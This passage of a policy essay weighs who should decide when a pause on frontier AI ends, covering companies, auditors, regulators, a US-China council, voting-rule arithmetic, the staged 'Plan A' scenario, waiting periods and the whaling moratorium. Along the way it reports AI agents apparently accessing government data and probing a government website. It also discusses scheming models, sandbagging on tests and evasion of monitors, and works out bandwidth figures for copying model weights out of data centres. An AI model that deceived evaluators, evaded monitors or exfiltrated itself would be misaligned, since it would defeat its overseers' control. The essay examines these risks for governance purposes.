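Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should never have been the one to make it. One reason is OpenAI's record on disclosure. When its agents accessed Australian government medical data, the company apparently took weeks to tell officials. Another reason is that a company that holds back a model gives its competitors an opportunity to get ahead.

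### Outside auditors

Auditors have less to gain from letting progress resume, but they usually see only what the company shows them. Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Outsiders sometimes find problems on their own. The evaluator Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack into a Department of Education website, though OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote about it.

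Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with the kind of embedded evaluators he called for in September. They could learn things that a finished report leaves out, such as how many versions of a model failed before one passed. But they have only an employee's access, and employees can't normally stop a training run.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, so some auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against. Because the commitments are voluntary, an auditor who thought a restart was premature could object but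 probably couldn't prevent it.

Auditors also need customers, which gives them an incentive to approve models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that Anthropic pitched a draft bill to Congress that would let AI companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. This would remove the most direct incentive to approve a model, but an auditor who rejects one may still lose next year's contract.

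If a single auditor assessed all the companies, as Alaga and Schuett proposed, no company could choose a more lenient one, and every model would face the same tests and thresholds. Getting companies to agree would be difficult because a pause could cost them billions of dollars, and they may not want to give one organization that much discretion. Even if they signed, a company bound only by a contract could resume anyway and pay the penalty.

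### A national regulator

A regulator can stop a company that disagrees with it. In Amodei's November outline, government agencies, or private organizations that they license, would have to test frontier models for risks involving biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that companies would also assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally. They would all have to disclose serious incidents and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block commercial releases, internal training and internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, and a well-defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Amodei wants this in law because one company's defection could put the public at risk, even if the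 others behaved perfectly.

The power over internal work is essential at the self-improvement threshold, because a company could develop several generations of models without releasing any. Amodei's outline is much stronger on this point than the draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October. Under that draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that the government would also have to prove its case in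 court.

A model that is about to help someone build a weapon poses an imminent harm, but one that may pass a subtle flaw on to its successors might not cause harm until three generations later, when it would be hard to stop. A government that can act only against imminent harm could probably not keep a pause in place on the evidence anyone is likely to have.

Amodei's outline has a milder version of the same weakness, because it lets a regulator block a company but doesn't require the company to get approval first. If the regulator does nothing because it lacks staff, evidence or nerve, the company can go ahead. Under a licensing system, such as the charters that Sanders and Casar propose, the company has to wait. OpenAI's leaders appear to accept that the burden should fall on developers. They want AI companies to prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, according to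 AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes an Axios report. Licensing is the better fit for ending a pause, because the evidence will probably be ambiguous and a regulator with only a blocking power would then have to justify every extra month.

At the self-improvement threshold, a regulator would need to know how much of the research AI systems are doing, but the law doesn't require companies to report this in any detail. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

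Regulators don't profit from approving a model, but they still have a bias towards refusal. An official who approves a model that later causes a disaster will get the blame, while few people will notice the benefits lost by delaying one. Competition with China pushes their political superiors towards approval. In September, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot. A regulator whose head the president can fire at will would find it hard to resist that view.

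The companies could also influence whoever makes the decision. David Sacks, a White House adviser, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would shape the rules to suit itself. The problem is real, especially for licensed testers, even if the complaint is convenient for an opponent of regulation. Few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked for the companies that make such models. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that there needs to be "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies".

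Lotz reports that Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. A state such as California could then keep a restriction that the federal government had lifted. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would prevent this by overriding state AI laws, although it would also give Washington the power to block unsafe models.

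Courts could influence the decision by holding companies liable for harm after it occurs. Amodei thinks that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect companies from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees but doubts that liability would be enough on its own. Liability would give even a company with government approval a financial reason to hold back a model it knew to be dangerous. That reason is weakest for the worst outcomes, since a company couldn't pay damages that exceeded its total value.

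All of this needs a law. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Cohen expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. Democrats would need Republican votes to override the veto.

### A body of states

A national regulator can end only its own country's pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al.) would put an Executive Council in charge of an international pause, with the United States and China as its first members. Other states with significant power or leverage over AI development could join the council later. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing the agreement, so that it can adapt quickly, but they want as many countries as possible to join the coalition. Most members would therefore have no vote on the limits they must follow.

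Under the draft, the parties could change the limits on training after the agreement took effect, so the council could let progress resume by raising them. From the start, coalition authorities would also have to approve and monitor every training run between 10²² operations and the ban at 10²⁴. Officials would therefore have some experience approving and refusing runs before they had to decide whether progress should resume.

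With only two member governments, a majority vote would have to be unanimous, so each would have a veto unless the rules let either one act alone. Plan A, a proposal for a joint US and Chinese capability ceiling, would also depend on these two governments agreeing.

The council would be very good at detecting whether states were complying with the pause. Intelligence agencies and police would locate AI chips, and inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The United States and China would also each verify compliance independently, because neither trusts the other.

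The council would need more than a map of the world's chips to judge whether anyone has learned to align a superintelligence. It would have to examine models and research methods, which governments and companies guard closely. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of verifying the pause, and verifying that the pause can safely end would probably expose more. Finke's proposed organization would draft the conditions for resuming, but governments would still vote on them.

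Those votes would partly reflect each country's position in the race. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and they acknowledge that the agreement they propose would give up the American lead. A country that is behind could use a pause to catch up to the limit and might want to extend it until then, while a country that is ahead might want to resume sooner. Both would present their positions as judgments about safety, and there is no authority above the council to contradict them.

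### How the voting rule changes the outcome

Suppose five parties must all approve before progress resumes, and each is 80% likely to approve if resuming is safe. If their votes are independent, the chance that all five approve a safe resumption is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. To raise that chance to 80%, each party would have to be about 96% likely to approve.

Suppose that resuming is dangerous, and that each of five parties independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it is safe. If any party may resume alone, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The most optimistic party makes the decision, even if the other four have judged correctly. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

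The table compares these two rules with some intermediate ones, using the same assumptions.

| Who must approve | Chance of resuming when it is safe | Chance of resuming when it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | over 99.9% | 41% |
| Three of five | 94% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 74% | 0.05% |
| All five | 33% | 0.001% |
| Both of two | 64% | 1% |

On these numbers, unanimity among five is hard to justify. Requiring only three of the five votes makes a safe resumption almost three times as likely and keeps the chance of a dangerous one below 1%. A council of two does worse than three of five on both measures. The first row roughly describes the present, when each company decides for itself. With the six companies that have agreed to hire auditors, the chance of a dangerous resumption would rise from 41% to 47%.

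The assumption that the parties err independently is weak, because parties that rely on the same test results will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the shared evidence misleads everyone, and that the parties otherwise err independently, with each still wrong 10% of the time overall. The chance of a dangerous resumption under unanimity then rises from 0.001% to about 5%, and under a three-vote majority it is only slightly higher. Adding voters or raising the required majority would then reduce the risk very little. It would be more useful for each government to have its own testers with their own methods. This is a reason to let several teams examine the model even if only one body votes.

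Approvals may not be independent. If the leading country tends to favor resuming when its rival opposes it, the chance of unanimous approval will be below 33%.

Withdrawal clauses let a state that loses the vote leave after a notice period and resume on its own, so in effect any one party can decide that progress may resume. A strict voting rule makes withdrawal more tempting because it blocks more resumptions that a party sincerely believes are safe. The MIRI draft keeps enforcement measures in place against states that withdraw, so in practice its voting rule depends partly on those measures.

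### Establishing public consent

The Statement on Superintelligence also calls for strong public buy-in, which approval by any of these judges would not establish. Polls are the cheapest way to measure it. With a random sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error is about three percentage points, but the choice of question can easily shift the result by more than that. Respondents would also be judging a hypothetical system, and their answers might change after one bad incident or one medical breakthrough.

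Regulators could publish the evidence and invite comments before deciding. Alaga and Schuett expected that publishing developers' test results would similarly let outside researchers raise concerns, but they worried that the debate could become politicized and dominated by considerations other than safety. Comments can reveal a mistake in a safety case, but most come from people with strong views or a financial interest, so counting them is a poor way to gauge public consent.

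Elections measure consent better, but still imprecisely. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters in November's midterms had sent a message that they are "unhappy about AI". But they were choosing between candidates with positions on many issues, and voters who are unhappy about AI could want a pause, higher taxes on data centers or better rules for chatbots.

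The best available option is probably a legislative vote on a specific proposal to resume, held after the regulator has published its evidence. Voters could see how their representatives voted and punish them for it. But requiring this vote would add another veto. If resuming required approval from both the government and the legislature in each of five countries, and each of these ten bodies independently had an 80% chance of approving, all ten would approve only about 11% of the time.

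A requirement for public consent would also mean different things in different countries. China has no competitive national elections, so a vote in its legislature would reveal little about what Chinese citizens want. An agreement could let each country establish consent by its own procedures. That would be easier to negotiate, but it would make the condition nearly meaningless in some countries. If only the United States and China sat on the council, about four-fifths of the world's people would have no vote on a risk they would share.

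## Resuming in stages

Most of the detailed plans for ending a pause lift the restrictions in steps, so whoever has the final say on resuming would not have to approve superintelligence in a single decision. Each step produces evidence for the next, because developers can study a slightly stronger system instead of guessing about a much stronger one. Mistakes at the early steps also do less harm, because the system is weak enough that people can probably still shut it down.

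Resuming in stages only works if a failure shows up before the next stage. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, thinks it might not. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, he warns that a scheming model could go undetected until it was too late. Its developers might then go through several more stages based on evidence that was wrong from the start.

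Small risks also add up over many steps. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from the summer of 2026, includes a limit on how much existential risk each AI company may create, for example about 1% a month. With three companies at that limit, the total risk reaches 40% after 17 months. The group admits this is enormously high, but its example assumes a 75% risk at full speed and a United States that wants to stay ahead of China.

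### What regulators can loosen

The same proposals start by stopping all training, because companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Regulators could then relax this compute cap by lowering the percentage reserved for customers. The group suggests 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so a company that secretly used it to improve its models would also help its competitors. Auditors therefore wouldn't have to decide which research is really about safety.

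By the group's own account, fixed percentages add most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak, although a slowdown is worth more later. Regulators who lowered the minimums a little each year would make this worse by loosening the control as the models became more dangerous. That makes sense only if the safety evidence improves faster than the models do.

A capability ceiling limits the models' abilities directly. The parties agree on a maximum test score and raise it in steps. Developers can't predict exactly how capable a model will be, so they may learn only after training that it exceeds the ceiling. They could also teach a model to sandbag on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on AI research tasks and by having AI systems review the company's research for signs of cheating.

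Regulators could also limit which models may do AI research, as Westover et al. suggest. Their best guess is that a model should wait at least nine months after training before doing such research, though regulators could later shorten the wait. The public would probably get each model before the company's researchers could use it, and models able to sabotage their successors would start AI research later. The rule also slows progress most if self-improvement is fast, so people who doubt it will be have less reason to object. Auditors would have to judge what counts as AI research, which Westover et al. think is feasible with some practice.

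### Plan A from the first halt to the second

The fullest example of a staged exit is Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments intervene and delay superintelligence by ten years, to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario that its author contributed to. Around 2029, after a series of alarming advances, a US president offers China a joint system of regulation. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. The two governments take control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect. The forecasters estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of all chips. The monitoring equipment would take a year or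 two to develop. Meanwhile all new training stops, according to *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest of the scenario.

This first halt ends after long negotiations, and training resumes under "total research transparency". Companies must publish what happens in their training data centers, including their models' design and how they train and align them. Data centers that serve customers remain private. To accept this step, each government has to believe that it would notice if the other cheated, but it doesn't have to believe that anyone can align a superintelligence. That is reasonable for models only slightly stronger than those that already existed, and it leaves the harder questions for later.

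From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train stronger models under a capability ceiling. The United States and China raise the ceiling at the same time and rate, so neither gains on the other by agreeing. Each government regulates its own companies. Other countries follow the rules in exchange for access to the models and a share of the wealth, but have little say in what the rules are.

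In the mid-2030s the two governments halt progress again, this time at AI that equals top human experts in virtually every profession. The halt applies only to capabilities, so companies keep copying and deploying the models, and the economy grows so fast that governments limit growth to about one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs.

Kokotajlo's team chose this level because people may be able to control such systems without trusting them. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything a model does and report anything suspicious to humans. Testers train some AIs to evade the monitors and then fix the weaknesses this reveals. The data centers' connections are so slow that a model would need decades to send out a copy of itself.

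A slow outgoing connection makes it harder to copy a model out of a data center, but this protection may be hard to combine with an economy that runs on AI. If a model takes up ten terabytes, sending it at 100 kilobits per second would take about 25 years. But a million copies that each write 100 tokens a second produce roughly 1.6 gigabits per second, and a connection that fast could carry the model out in 14 hours. Data centers that only do research could keep the slow connection. Those that serve customers would depend on monitors to notice pieces of a model hidden in ordinary output.

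### From expert-level AI to superintelligence

The second halt is supposed to give the AIs time to solve alignment. With strong controls in place, Kokotajlo expects researchers to find that their models are still misaligned in some ways, such as occasionally being dishonest. They would improve the training data, redesign the models to be easier to understand, and look inside them to check the results. He is optimistic that a few years of this work, with huge investment, could produce AIs that are honest and cooperative in the situations people have tested.

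Kokotajlo calls this alignment "non-robust", because it might fail in an unfamiliar situation and the AIs might build successors that lack it. But the AIs could do alignment research themselves. He imagines a billion of them thinking 100 times as fast as people, and finds it plausible that they would need only a few years to develop a robust solution, perhaps a new kind of AI whose behavior they could prove things about. He thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough for humans working alone.

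He says people at MIRI expect the plan to fail before this point. They think decision makers would approve AIs that seemed aligned but weren't, so the workforce would be unreliable from the start. This is the most serious objection to the sequence, because passing a test may reveal little about a model that recognizes tests. Control could keep such AIs from escaping, but it couldn't make them do good alignment research, and their mistakes might be too subtle for people to notice.

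Around 2040, governments in the scenario become very certain that the AIs are fully aligned and hand them what Astral Codex Ten calls the sovereignty layer, which is the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Humans continue to make day-to-day policy. If a leader ordered a nuclear launch as part of a coup, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse.

Superintelligence requires stronger evidence, since a method that works for expert-level AI may fail for something much more intelligent. In the scenario, the AIs start building it soon after the handover, but Astral Codex Ten explains that this was for narrative flow. If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, they should be given that time. Humans would therefore rely heavily on the AIs' judgment about the last step. If the governments were wrong to trust them in 2040, nobody else would be in a good position to correct the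 mistake later.

The table sets out what the governments have to believe at each step. The United States and China make the main decisions until the handover.

| Step | What the governments must believe | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Halt training, around 2029 | The race is too dangerous, and each side can check that the other has stopped | The race continues |
| Resume under open research | Cheating would be visible | The first halt continues |
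| Raise the ceiling, from the early 2030s | The next level of AI is controllable | The ceiling stays where it is |
| Use expert-level AI for alignment research, from the mid-2030s | The AIs can't escape, and later that they are honest | People keep them under strict control and get less research from them |
| Hand over the sovereignty layer, around 2040 | The AIs are fully aligned | The second halt continues |
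| Build superintelligence, in 2040 or much later | The alignment methods also work for far more capable systems | The AIs keep working on the problem |

If alignment remains unsolved, the governments can extend the second halt indefinitely. Kokotajlo says the plan never forces them to hand over power or build superintelligence, whereas under Finke's proposal a deadlock ends the agreement by default. But if the economy kept doubling every year during a five-year extension, it would end up 32 times as large and depend almost entirely on AIs that nobody had shown to be robustly aligned. The plan's authors also doubt that the agreement would last for many decades.

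Kokotajlo thinks people would probably solve alignment if they carried out Plan A really well. But overall he thinks "we are not going to solve these problems in time". The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 4% to 17% that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe. He still prefers Plan A to any alternative he knows of.

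The main alternative to Plan A is Plan S, which stops the development of stronger models at the start and might resume it after several years of planning. The authors think Plan S could be better if the agreement is stable and stronger AI adds more danger than its contribution to safety research removes. They favor Plan A because they expect an agreement to be fragile and expert-level AI to be useful. The plans differ on whether the long halt should come before or after anyone builds expert-level AI, and the evidence about current models can't settle which is better.

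### Waiting periods

Waiting periods, which end on a set date, are much less ambitious, and companies can adopt them without a treaty. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's proposal for an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. The wait would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities". Anthropic's 14-day version may also get longer.

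Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated how much these measures would delay two milestones. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
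|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |
| Wait of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |

Anthropic decided to postpone pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's research continues during the postponement.

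These are medians of wide distributions. The estimates for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. A company could avoid most of the waiting by arguing that many small improvements did not make its AI "significantly" more capable. Both analyses used the same underlying model, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

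Gould and Bostock explain that a wait does so little because research carries on with the best model that has already finished its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one. A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose that progress is proportional to the ability of the models doing the research, and that this ability doubles every *T*₀ months without a wait. With a wait of *w* months, it doubles every *T* months, where

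*T* = *T*₀ × 2^(*w*/*T*)

If ability would otherwise double every six months, a two-month wait increases the doubling time to about 7.3 months. If it would double every month, the same wait increases the doubling time to two months, halving the speed. In that case, a 14-day wait would do little, increasing the doubling time to only about 1.3 months, while a nine-month wait would increase it to about 4.3. This calculation leaves out many things, including bottlenecks in computing power, but it shows why a wait matters most once the self-improvement loop is fast.

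In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improvement will take six more generations of Claude to reach dangerous levels, so a 14-day wait for each would total 84 days. But Lifland thinks even the short wait is good practice for a longer one.

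### What a company learns while it waits

Anthropic's commitment doesn't require the company to show anything by the 14th day. The wording Häggström quotes covers only research on improving capabilities, so staff may use a new model for other work. Two weeks of such use could reveal problems that a short review misses, as later use did with Claude Mythos Preview, but only if somebody monitors it for them.

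The delay to pretraining is slightly different, because Anthropic may extend it. The company plans to use the time to improve the next model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Constantin reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards work, and that Anthropic has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These are real efforts, but an outsider can't use them to judge when the company should start training. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the delay. Anthropic therefore also has no particular problem that it could show it had fixed.

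A better rule would require testing during the wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a law under which a developer sends an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of a model. For a fixed number of days afterward, the developer may use that version only for safety testing. The minimum would start at ten days and could rise to 90, partly because more capable models may have problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear over long tasks or when many copies work together. An auditor could allow early use of a particular version in an emergency, for example to stop a model already causing damage.

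The developer could continue training during the wait. annawang considered blocking this too, but thought developers would then submit fewer versions for testing and build up an overhang of unused research. The proposal favors a fixed number of days, which would require a developer to run the tests but not to pass them. It mentions that the wait could instead last until the developer meets some condition. That would make the wait a proper safety check, but the developer couldn't be sure when it would end.

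One compromise would be to keep the date but postpone it automatically if testers report a serious problem. Most models would pass through on schedule. The testers would need enough access to find problems and enough independence to report them, but they wouldn't have to prove that a model was safe.

### Going back a step

A staged plan also needs rules for tightening restrictions again. Kokotajlo expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess, and perhaps restart training with a different design. The AI Futures Project says companies should prepare for events such as a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or a model that tries to get unmonitored access to the company's data center. A model that tried to align its successor to itself would be an even clearer reason to return to an earlier stage.

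In the Plan A scenario, a government that disliked something the other side's companies were doing would "talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it" (quoted in *Executive summary*). This is flexible, but a dangerous practice would continue while the governments argued. It would be safer if certain events automatically lowered the capability ceiling and both governments had to agree before raising it again. The list of events would inevitably miss something, so the governments would still need to talk.

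A developer can easily withdraw a model that runs only in its own data centers, but undoing the model's work is harder. If the model has done AI research for nine months, it has probably written code, produced training data and helped design its successors, all of which might contain the same flaw as the model. The developer would have to check or discard them. A waiting period reduces this problem by giving the developer more time to find a flaw before the model contributes to any work. By the late 2030s in Plan A, governments would also have to consider the economic effects of withdrawing the AIs that were doing most of the jobs.

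Under the plan, countries would go back mainly by destroying computer chips. Kokotajlo worries that if the agreement ended after years of construction, the countries would resume racing with 10 or even 100 times the computing power they had before. In the scenario, the United States therefore builds its new data centers in Mongolia, and China builds its new ones in Canada. If the agreement breaks down, each country can try to seize the other's data centers, and the owner is expected to destroy the chips before losing them. Another option is to give each side a switch that disables the other's new chips.

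Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, thinks building the data centers is a good idea only if verification and this mutual destruction both work reliably and rapid progress has large benefits. Another version of the plan avoids the problem by severely restricting the supply of chips while letting algorithms continue to improve. A participant in an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* guessed that this could often gain 15 to 30 years on its own. There would be fewer chips to destroy, but the better algorithms would remain.

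Governments can't recall a model's weights after someone has published or stolen them, because the weights are a file that anyone can copy. They could order people to delete the file, but couldn't know whether every copy was gone. People who have the file can also remove the model's safeguards and run it on hidden chips. Plan A therefore advises against publishing the weights of frontier models. On the scenario's default path, superintelligence arrives only two months after expert-level AI, so a secret project that obtained an expert-level model would already be most of the way to superintelligence.

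Published methods are even harder to take back, since researchers can remember them and rediscover the details. Plan A nevertheless requires companies to publish their methods, because publication helps safety researchers and makes cheating easier to detect. If algorithms became twice as efficient every two years during a ten-year agreement, each chip could do as much work at the end as 32 did at the start. Destroying all the new chips would therefore not return the countries to their old capabilities.

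The scenario's plan is to slow the improvement of algorithms, which would reduce this effect. One critic in the online discussion thinks the plan should go much further and restrict what researchers may tell each other, in case someone publishes an algorithm efficient enough to create superintelligence on modest hardware. A defender of the plan replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. Another participant asked how an agreement could remain stable if only the American and Chinese governments knew the algorithm, since each could then use it in secret. The critic conceded that this would still be very bad. If such an algorithm did become public, destroying the large data centers would no longer be enough to return to an earlier stage.

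## The risk that a pause never ends

If restrictions persist by default, a staged plan can stall at any stage, and a pause meant to last a few years can last for decades without anyone having chosen that. Something like this happened to nuclear power in Germany. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, the German government suspended a plan to keep the country's reactors running longer and shut down the oldest ones, at first for three months. Those reactors never restarted. Parliament voted that summer to phase out nuclear power, and the last German reactors closed in April 2023.

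### How a temporary halt hardens

The condition for resuming may be too vague for anyone to meet. In a 2023 essay that is still the fullest case against an indefinite pause, the researcher Matthew Barnett pointed out that many people fear a scheming AI most. Barnett doubted that companies, if required to, could prove in six months, or even in decades, that they hadn't built one. A vague condition makes this worse, because there is no agreed standard for showing that someone who remains unconvinced is wrong.

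The standard can also rise as developers approach it. Building a nuclear power plant is legal in the United States, but Barnett notes that capacity has been essentially flat since 1990, partly because regulators could keep adding requirements. An AI pause would give regulators another reason to add requirements, because the overhang grows as the pause continues. A cautious regulator might reasonably want stronger evidence after ten years than after one, so safety research would have to improve faster than the overhang grows.

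Some groups would gain from keeping the ban, whatever its original purpose. These include workers who expect AI to take their jobs and inspectors whose jobs would depend on the ban. Companies that sell models at the permitted level might also come to favor it because it would protect them from competition with better models.

Fear of blame biases regulators towards refusal, and it would also discourage officials from lifting a pause. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that even people who sincerely want to resume might keep putting it off each time a launch date arrives, like a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. The same result could occur even if nobody procrastinated. If the decision makers are always fairly young and healthy, each group may prefer to wait a few decades, and by then another group with the same preference has replaced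 it. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this when several developers are free to act, but he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

The last mechanism is economic and could keep AI development from restarting even after governments allowed it. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that only two forces drive AI forward: cheaper computing and growing investment. Investment depends on momentum and market sentiment. A pause would break that momentum, investors would be hard to win back, and the field would enter an "AI winter", with progress coming only from cheaper computing.

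This is a good argument that a short pause could cause a long delay, but a poor one that the delay would be permanent. The price of computing has historically halved every two to three years. With a flat budget, developers would get ten times as much computing power after roughly seven to ten years and a hundred times as much after 13 to 20. That is a long wait by the standards of 2026, but it would end, and the field recovered from the AI winters of the 1970s and late 1980s. The argument also leaves out better algorithms, which existing models at the self-improvement threshold could help to find. Investors who had fled would also not be buying chips to use when the pause ended, so wolajacy's fear partly offsets the fear of an overhang.

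Skills may be harder to recover than money. After decades of building very little, the American nuclear industry added two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, and the project finished about seven years late at more than double the original cost. AI researchers would probably lose less skill, because they could keep using and studying existing models during a pause. But if the pause lasted 40 years, few people alive at the end would have trained a frontier model.

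### The whaling moratorium

The best historical test of these mechanisms is the moratorium on commercial whaling. A 1946 convention established the International Whaling Commission to conserve whales so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way. In 1982 the Commission voted 25 to 7 to set catch limits for commercial whaling to zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. The text committed the Commission to keep the zero limits under review, using the best scientific advice, rather than make them permanent. By 1990 at the latest, the Commission was to assess the effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits.

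The Commission's scientists then did roughly what anyone would want alignment researchers to do during a pause. The earlier method for setting quotas had needed facts that biologists couldn't measure well, such as how quickly a whale population would grow back. The new method, the Revised Management Procedure, needed only past catch records and regular surveys of whale numbers. Its developers tested competing versions on simulated whale populations over 100 years, including cases in which the surveys or catch records were badly wrong. The procedure allowed no catch from a stock below 54% of its estimated original size.

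The Scientific Committee unanimously recommended the procedure, but the Commission declined to adopt it in 1993, and the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. A year later the Commission accepted the procedure in principle, but would not use it to set quotas until members had also agreed on a system of inspectors and observers. Members negotiated over that system for more than a decade, adding disputes about animal welfare, DNA records and who should pay, and in 2006 they accepted that they had reached an impasse.

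There were good reasons to ask for inspectors, since Soviet fleets had secretly killed about 180,000 whales and a quota without observers might have meant little. But several governments had also come to oppose commercial whaling however many whales there were, so no survey could satisfy them. In 2018 a majority of the Commission declared that its role included restoring whale populations to their levels before industrial whaling, a much higher standard than the one in the scientists' procedure.

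The International Whaling Commission needs three-quarters of the votes cast to change a catch limit, so lifting its moratorium on commercial whaling takes the same majority as imposing it did. In 2006 members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary, but it stayed in place. Japan's 2018 proposal for resuming whaling lost by 41 to 27, and 18 of those 68 votes would have been enough to block it. Most members have no whaling industry, so lifting the ban would have angered some of their voters and gained their governments almost nothing.

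The main problem was therefore not vagueness but the lack of any obligation to act. The scientists gave a precise and well-tested answer to the question in the original text, but the 1990 deadline only required the Commission's members to "consider" a change. Drafters of an AI pause who worry about permanence should specify what happens after the evidence has been gathered. For example, they could have the limit rise unless a majority votes to stop it, or use a sunset clause, which is a cruder way to do the same thing.

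The analogy with AI is weak. Whaling was a small and declining industry, and people had substitutes for nearly everything it produced. Some of the world's richest companies back advanced AI, as do governments that expect it to decide their military and economic position. A coalition that wanted to restart AI development would therefore be far stronger than the one that wanted to restart whaling.

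Whaling countries could also opt out. Norway had formally objected to the moratorium, so it wasn't bound, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission and later rejoined with a reservation. Japan left in 2019 and now hunts in its own waters. These exits probably helped the moratorium survive, because the countries that most wanted to hunt whales no longer had to fight it. The parties to an AI pause couldn't tolerate such exceptions, since one country's superintelligence would affect everyone. They would have to satisfy the dissenters, coerce them or let the pause collapse.

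If a whale quota turns out to be too high, the International Whaling Commission can lower it the next year and most stocks will recover, but a decision to build a superintelligence may be impossible to correct. An AI safety method would also be much harder to test in advance, because nobody can simulate a superintelligence the way biologists could simulate hundreds of plausible whale populations. So a body that hesitated over a unanimous recommendation from alignment researchers might be behaving more sensibly than the Whaling Commission did.

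### How likely a very long pause is

Barnett put the chance that society would impose an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. An indefinite pause here means legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a free market and have no fixed expiry date, though they need not last forever. The estimate also covers indefinite bans that governments adopt deliberately and rules so strict that they amount to a ban, so it isn't the chance that a temporary pause would fail to end.

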